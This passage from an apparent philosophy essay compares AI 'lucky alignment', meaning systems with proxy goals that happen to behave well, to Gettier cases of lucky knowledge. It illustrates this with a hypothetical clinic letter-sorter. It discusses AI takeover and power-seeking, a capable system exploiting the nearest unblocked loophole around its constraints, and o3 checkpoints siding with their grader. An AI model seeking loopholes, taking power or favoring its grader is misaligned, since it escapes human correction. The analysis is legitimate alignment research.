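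Carlsmith also compares such systems to image classifiers. People can fool classifiers with altered pictures that no human would misread, but the classifiers still recognize cats in new photographs well enough to be useful. He suspects that recognizing a cat takes a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image. Rejecting rogue options seems to him more like recognizing a cat, because the system only has to filter out bad actions, not find the most honest one.

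Schmonesty is a proxy goal, but its agreement with honesty need not be a coincidence. Bob and Sally agree about most cases because their concepts are nearly the same. But letter length and urgency are very different concepts, and they agree only because of how certain doctors write. Carlsmith's argument is therefore a good reason to tolerate inexact goals, but a weaker reason to tolerate goals that match the intended one by coincidence.

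The number of dangerous situations a system faces matters too. Suppose schmonesty leads to disaster in one of every 10,000 dangerous situations, and the situations are independent. A system that faces 100 of them has about a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one that faces 10,000 has a 63% chance. Behavior that is safe enough in a small trial may therefore be too dangerous in a system that millions of people use.

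A capable system might also look for the exceptions. Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which a system pursuing a long-term aim under a constraint finds a harmful route that the constraint doesn't quite cover. If the system cares about schmonesty, any lie that counts as "schmonest" is such a route. Carlsmith replies that nobody has yet given a well-developed argument that slightly different constraints would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking. Nobody has shown that they probably wouldn't either, so the burden of proof matters here.

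Carlsmith accepts that strange motives make a system's behavior harder to predict, and he thinks relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous. He is hopeful mainly about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work could help make later systems safe.

### Avoiding catastrophe by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that "luck could be enough" to avoid an AI takeover. He put the chance of avoiding one at more than 10%, even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In the future he pictured, fairly simple measures work better than anyone could count on. For example, companies train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and try hard to provoke bad behavior so they can train it away. Well-behaved systems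 then outnumber the others and help keep them in check. He compared such patchy protection to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky's estimate is about outcomes, not about what alignment is. In his lucky future, some systems might have goals that nobody intended but never do serious harm. Someone can accept his estimate and still deny that those systems are aligned. Similarly, someone can deny that the man looking at the stopped clock knows the time and still expect him to catch his train.

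Karnofsky did not recommend relying on luck. He thought extra effort was especially valuable because things could go either way. Part of his case has also weakened. Models then learned mainly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which he thought made them easier to align. He guessed that training would move in a worse direction. Reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part, and in Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, later checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader.

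### Knowledge that is true by luck

Some epistemologists think that luck and knowledge are compatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains that Stephen Hetherington agrees Smith was lucky to be right about the man with ten coins in his pocket, and that he came close to not knowing. But Hetherington thinks Smith still knows, though his knowledge is of a poor and insecure kind.

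Most epistemologists find this an odd way to talk. Hetherington replies that such knowledge is so rare that nobody is used to it. Rarity also helps explain why someone might overestimate the value of avoiding Gettier cases. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that it makes no difference to an inquirer whether a justified true belief also meets whatever further condition rules out such cases. Since Gettier cases seldom occur, people could easily mistake the value of having justified true beliefs for the value of meeting that condition.

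But lucky alignment need not be rare. Nine of the ten assistants trained on the clinic's records learned the same proxy goal. Copies of a system also share its luck, so they can all fail at once, which would be unlikely for a hundred people with unrelated lucky beliefs. If 100 clinics use the same letter-sorter and a new regulation requires them all to adopt the form, every copy will start failing on the same day.

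In *Knowledge and Luck*, Chernyak (2020) also allows some lucky knowledge, but only where good luck makes up for earlier bad luck. On his view, the man looking at the stopped clock knows the time and Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, but Smith lacks knowledge in both of Gettier's cases. Lucky guesses and wishful thinking don't count as knowledge either. It is not obvious why Smith lacks knowledge on this view, since he too seems to have had bad luck that good luck then cancelled.

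To apply this view to AI, we have to decide whether learning the wrong goal in training is itself bad luck. If it is, almost any proxy goal that leads to good behavior could count as aligned. If it isn't, the view covers only unusual cases, such as the assistant that moves to a clinic with fixed-length forms, where a scanner happens to add pages to the urgent patients' files.

A more general reason to tolerate some luck is that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, no theory of knowledge that allows for fallible evidence can eliminate it. A woman with reliable senses has a twin in another possible world who has all the same experiences but is being deceived about everything by a demon. The woman is lucky not to be in her twin's place. An assistant that sorts by urgency also needs some luck in its circumstances, but that luck doesn't make up for a faulty goal.

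Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, defends the majority view by connecting his modal condition with people's attitudes to risk, since people are far less tolerant of errors that could easily have happened than of remote ones. If this is right, luck can matter even when everything turns out well, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend endangers people even if nobody is coming the other way.

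An evaluator who followed Hetherington could call the letter-sorter insecurely aligned, while one who followed Pritchard would say that it behaves well but isn't aligned. Both could give the clinic the same advice about the form. The choice of words matters more when other people repeat the verdict, because they can easily shorten "aligned, as long as the doctors keep writing long letters" to "aligned".

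### What people need the verdict for

Edward Craig's work suggests a reason to keep the stricter use of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craig argued in 1990 that people need the concept of knowledge because it helps them identify reliable informants. A traveler going to Larissa has to choose a guide before finding out whose directions are right. A guide with a merely correct opinion would do well enough on this trip, but "ask her, she knows the way" is useful advice only if it picks out people whose directions others can depend on.

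People use alignment verdicts in a similar way, though Craig was not writing about AI. The people who act on a verdict usually didn't run the tests, and they will use the system in conditions the evaluator never saw. A second clinic might buy the assistant because an evaluator at the first clinic called it aligned. If "aligned" included systems that are aligned by luck, the second clinic would learn only that the assistant had behaved well at the first.

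A defender of lucky alignment could reply that a verdict can come with stated limits, as a medicine does. The evaluator could certify the letter-sorter only for clinics where doctors write more about urgent patients. But she can do this only if she has discovered what the assistant relies on. If she hasn't, she can't warn the buyers who most need it.

Craig's account also has limits as an argument against luck. At the clinic whose insurer never changes its rule, the letter-sorter is a perfectly reliable guide to who is urgent, so the account gives that clinic no reason to reject it. Klemens Kappel and Christoph Kelp propose instead that the purpose of the concept of knowledge is to mark the point at which people can stop inquiring. If "aligned" works like that, people can stop testing a system once it is called aligned. With a letter-sorter, stopping would be a mistake in most places, since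 further testing is how people would find out about the letters.

### Kindness that depends on the master

A different objection applies even if good behavior is certain to last. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that depending on such luck would be bad even if it never ran out, because people who live at the mercy of a superior are not free.

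Sparrow's argument comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A kind dictator who never interferes unfairly still dominates his subjects, because they have no way to stop him if he changes his mind.

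Sparrow accepts that a friendly AI could be useful as a tool that asks people what they want and then does it. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can check it when the reasons given for its use don't convince them, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could check a superintelligent system.

Sparrow then considers a system that is guaranteed never to want to harm people. He admits that this case strains intuitions about freedom, but he still thinks the system would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that if its motives could never change, any error in them would be permanent.

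If Sparrow is right, even secure alignment would not be enough, so his argument gives no reason to prefer secure alignment to lucky alignment. His argument depends on who can overrule whom. The letter-sorter doesn't dominate the clinic, because the receptionist can change its bookings or switch it off. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would dominate everyone, even if it had exactly the intended goal.

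Luck may still make domination harder to challenge. Pettit requires that people be able to contest decisions that don't serve their interests. Suppose an urgent patient with a short letter complains about having to wait. The clinic sincerely tells him that the assistant judged his case less urgent. He can dispute that judgment, but he can't object to the rule that actually kept him waiting, because nobody has told him about it.

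Carlsmith agrees with Sparrow that people should not aim for a benevolent AI ruler. He points out that even a system with perfect long-term aims would have a motive to take over, and he wants systems that accept correction instead. But he is willing to rely partly on a system's own unwillingness to go rogue when it has the option. For Sparrow, a system with that option is already a master if going rogue would give it control over people. Carlsmith also recommends restricting the options themselves, which would go further toward meeting Sparrow's objection.

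### Objections to the comparison

All these arguments apply theories of knowledge to alignment, but knowledge and alignment may be too different for that. Goals are not true or false, so the arguments have to use good behavior in place of truth, and the standard for good behavior is often vaguer. For example, two of the clinic's doctors might disagree about how urgent 20 in every 1,000 patients are. The assistant's ten mistakes per 1,000 would then be fewer than the doctors' disagreements, and it would be unclear whether some of those ten were mistakes.

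This limits how precisely anyone can measure lucky alignment, but it doesn't make the idea meaningless. If the form cuts correct placements from 990 to 500, a disagreement about 20 patients can't explain the drop. The idea of succeeding by luck also applies to more than beliefs, as Sosa's example of the archer and the two gusts of wind shows.

Another objection is that alignment comes in degrees, whereas philosophers usually treat knowledge as all or nothing. Laurence BonJour thinks degrees cause trouble for knowledge too. If a belief needs some minimum probability to be knowledge, any minimum below certainty looks arbitrary. Suppose the minimum is 90%, and someone has two independent beliefs that are each 90% probable. The probability that both are true is only 81%, so she could know that each is true but could not know that both are. BonJour concludes that knowledge requires conclusive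 reasons, and that people know far less than they think.

Alignment avoids part of this problem because an evaluator doesn't need to find one natural dividing line. She can report that 490 of the letter-sorter's 990 correct placements depend on how the doctors write. Hetherington would say that knowledge also varies in quality, which would make alignment and knowledge less different than they look. But the decision to use a system is still yes or no, so BonJour's arithmetic applies here too. If a company approves a system after reaching 95% confidence that it meets each of ten independent standards, it should be only about 60% confident that the system meets all ten.

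The comparison might also give too much weight to how people use the word "know". The case against lucky knowledge relies heavily on intuitions about examples, which people may not all share. In a 2001 study by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people of East Asian or Indian descent were more willing than European Americans to say that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge. Later attempts to repeat the study did not find this difference. But even if everyone agreed about "know", that would not settle how to use "aligned", which researchers define in several incompatible ways.

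The best reply is to draw distinctions from theories of knowledge, then choose between definitions of alignment by asking what people need the word for. Some philosophers object to Craig's method because they doubt that the purpose of the word "know" reveals what knowledge is. That objection is weaker for "alignment", a technical term that researchers are still defining. They can call the letter-sorter aligned because it behaves well today, but a clinic about to adopt the form will then need another word for the assistant it should buy.
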